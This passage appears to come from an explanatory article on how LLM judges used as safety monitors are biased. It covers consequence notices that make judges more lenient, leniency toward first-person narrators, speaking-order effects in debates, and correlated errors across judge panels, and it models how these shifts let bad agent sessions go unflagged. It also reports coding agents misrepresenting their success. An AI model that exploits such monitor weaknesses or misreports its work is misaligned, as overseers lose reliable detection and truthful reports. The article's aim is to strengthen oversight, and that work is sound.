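| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |

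DeepSeek-R1 caught 30% fewer of the harmful responses when given the deployment notice, but this is the largest effect among dozens of comparisons and probably overstates the typical one. On subtly harmful responses, the shift averaged −5.9 points for HarmBench and −1.3 for WildGuard. Across all types of response in these two sets, Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 points, but their detailed tables show smaller average shifts of −2.7 points for HarmBench and −0.5 for WildGuard.

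The notices did not always make the judges more lenient. With the shutdown notice, DeepSeek-V3 rated 66% of the MT-Bench refusals unsafe, up from 55% at baseline. On HarmBench, the notices mostly reduced false alarms about safe responses, so part of the shift there was an improvement.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched this reasoning for words about retraining, shutdown, deployment or stakes, and report no matches in 4,560 judgments made with a notice. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the effect. But a keyword search can miss a paraphrase. The search also may not have worked properly, because the list included common words such as "consequence" and "production", which should turn up occasionally in thousands of assessments of harmful text.

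The experiment also doesn't show why the verdicts changed. Gupta and colleagues call the behaviour "evaluation faking" and suggest that training has taught judges to avoid conflict. They found it paradoxical that the deployment notice made judges more lenient, because they expected judges to be stricter about a model that millions of people would use. Favouritism towards the model being judged would explain this leniency, since a good score helps that model in all three conditions. But the threat of shutdown should then have the strongest effect, and it had the weakest on the subtly harmful HarmBench responses, at −4.3 points on average, compared with −6.4 for retraining and −7.0 for deployment.

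A simpler explanation is that any official-sounding notice would have shifted the verdicts. Gupta and colleagues didn't test a notice that left out the consequences, so they can't rule this out.

### A speaker called "Me"

A judge's verdict on a conflict can also depend on who seems to be describing it. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton used real arguments between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack. They replaced one editor's username with "Me" and left the messages unchanged. The table shows the average results for four models.

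| Question | Share of answers | Real usernames | Attacker called "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the conversation end in a personal attack? | Yes | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| Who made a personal attack? | The attacker | 78.5% | 72.0% |
| Whose behaviour was more problematic? | The attacker | 66.7% | 58.5% |

The models noticed the attack about as often as before, but they blamed the attacker less. When they had to judge from the build-up alone, without the final message, the share blaming the attacker fell from 48.2% to 38.3%. The drop varied widely between models. With the attack visible, it was 19.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.2 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 2.1 for GPT-4.1 mini.

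Farzi and colleagues think the models side with the narrator, much as they flatter users. Some models may instead avoid answering "Me" because it sounds as if they are naming themselves. Replacing the username with another unusual label, such as "Speaker X", would help distinguish these explanations.

*What Did They Mean?* (2026) avoided this problem by telling similar stories in the first and third person. Models went along with the narrator's account in 13 of 36 first-person cases and 7 of 36 third-person cases, but with so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

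This matters for oversight because agents often describe their own work in the first person. Neither study tests whether a monitor is more lenient towards an agent that writes "I". Until someone tests this, replacing names and pronouns with neutral labels such as "the agent" is an easy precaution.

### Order effects in debates

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Some researchers hope this will help judges assess claims they couldn't check alone, but it brings back position effects because one side has to speak first.

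In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), AI judges decided legal cases after reading arguments from two other models. Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge, and eight judges significantly favoured one position in the order. To check whether random variation explained these results, the researchers measured how consistently the judges decided cases without any arguments. Repeating each debate in the same order would be a better control, because reading arguments could itself make a judge less consistent.

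Earlier work found similar effects. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports that position and labels influenced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as debate judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports much stronger position effects in less capable judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Averaging over both orders is harder in a debate than in an ordinary comparison. The second speaker responds to the first, so swapping the speeches would put replies before the claims they answer. Running the debate again with the other side first solves this, but it changes the arguments. Side labels are easier to swap, and *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) tests them separately from speaking order.

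Speaking order affects debates between models even when there is no judge. In *When Order Matters* (2026), models of different ability debated and then took a majority vote. When the strongest model spoke first rather than last, it had more influence and the group's answers were more accurate.

People may favour the first speaker too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and chose between two suspects. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. However, the study used only four stories, and the speaking order within each story never changed. The result compares two stories with two others, so the second pair may have been harder.

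### Whether different judges make the same mistakes

A second judge, added from another company as a precaution, may make many of the same mistakes as the first. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority's label as correct.

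Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was equivalent to, using 1 / [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n], the inverse of the earlier variance factor for averaging n judges. With nine judges and an average correlation between their errors of ρ = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, and when they all gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of pairs, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%.

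Choosing judges from different model families hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different families and 0.44 between judges from the same family. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the panel's value to 1.9 votes. On RewardBench's pairs of answers, the panel was worth 2.0 votes. All nine judges leaned towards the answer labelled A in these pairs.

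Some of these shared mistakes may be due to ambiguous sentences, which people also disagreed on. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Kohli made this estimate by drawing labels at random from the pooled human answers, so it ignores any habits of individual raters.

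More capable judges may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models that share a developer or architecture. A different kind of judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text.

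These studies measure all kinds of errors, so they don't show how far models share context effects in particular. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models agreed with each other 3.0 percentage points more often when stories of moral conflict were told in the first person, which may mean that first-person wording shifts different models' judgments in the same direction.

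### A small shift at a fixed threshold

Suppose a monitor scores a million agent sessions and flags those above a threshold. It catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Then a change in the prompt lowers every score by 0.25 in log-odds, which is close to the average effect of Gupta and colleagues' notices on the subtly harmful HarmBench responses. If the scores follow a standard logistic curve, the log-odds of a flag fall by the same amount:

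bad sessions: log(0.90 / 0.10) − 0.25 = 1.95, or 87.5% flagged

harmless sessions: log(0.01 / 0.99) − 0.25 = −4.85, or 0.78% flagged

The number of missed cases depends on how common bad sessions are. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Serious problems can be much rarer. In *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, Tarre (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of records, and none at the highest level. This makes one in 10,000 a plausible second base rate, though the number of alerts may differ from the number of real cases.

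| Per million sessions | 2% bad, before | 2% bad, after | 0.01% bad, before | 0.01% bad, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions missed | 2,000 | 2,500 | 10 | 12 or 13 |
| False alarms | 9,800 | 7,650 | 10,000 | 7,800 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 65% | 70% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

The monitor misses a quarter more bad sessions at either base rate. That is 500 more when bad sessions are common and only two or three more when they are rare, but a single missed case could be serious. Someone who reviewed only the flagged sessions would think the monitor had improved, because a larger share of its flags would be correct.

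### Remedies

Developers can keep the prompt neutral with almost no effort by leaving out what will happen to the monitored model. They can also set the threshold with the same prompt they use in operation, so that it corrects for any constant bias the prompt causes. The threshold can't correct for the effects of wording that varies between records, such as an agent's account of its own work.

Asking a judge both whether the agent broke a rule and whether it kept to the rules can expose the kind of contradiction that judges showed in toxicity and jailbreak detection. But it could give human reviewers more cases than they can check. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 5.8% of items in Hwang and colleagues' tests. At that rate, a million sessions would produce 58,000 contradictions, about twice the number of flags in the 2% example. The rate would probably be lower for routine sessions, because most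 of them are clear. Asking both questions would also miss general leniency, because a lenient judge can consistently say that no rule was broken and that the agent kept to the rules.

A second judge helps somewhat, even if its errors overlap with the first one's. Suppose each judge misses 10% of bad sessions and falsely flags 1% of good ones, and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel. Both judges will miss the same 4.5% of bad sessions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Flagging every session that either judge flags would cut misses from 10% to 4.5% and raise false alarms from 1% to 1.6%. Lowering the first judge's threshold until its false alarms also reached 1.6% would cut misses to 6.4%, which provides much of the benefit without a second judge.

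Human spot checks of unflagged sessions work best when problems are common. After the shift in the example, about one in 400 unflagged sessions is bad at the higher base rate, but only one in 80,000 at the lower one. The records can also be too long for people to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by the evaluation group METR that involved about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR used AI to analyse them and spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis.

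People's time may be better spent labelling a fixed set of test sessions, which developers can rerun whenever they change the prompt or the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends a test like this before a new judge scores anything important. If only the judge's zero point has moved, developers can adjust the threshold, but if the ranking has changed, they need to rescore the old items. The test should compare scores as well as verdicts. With 200 bad sessions, a shift of 0.25 would lower every session's score but change only about five verdicts, which could easily be mistaken for noise.
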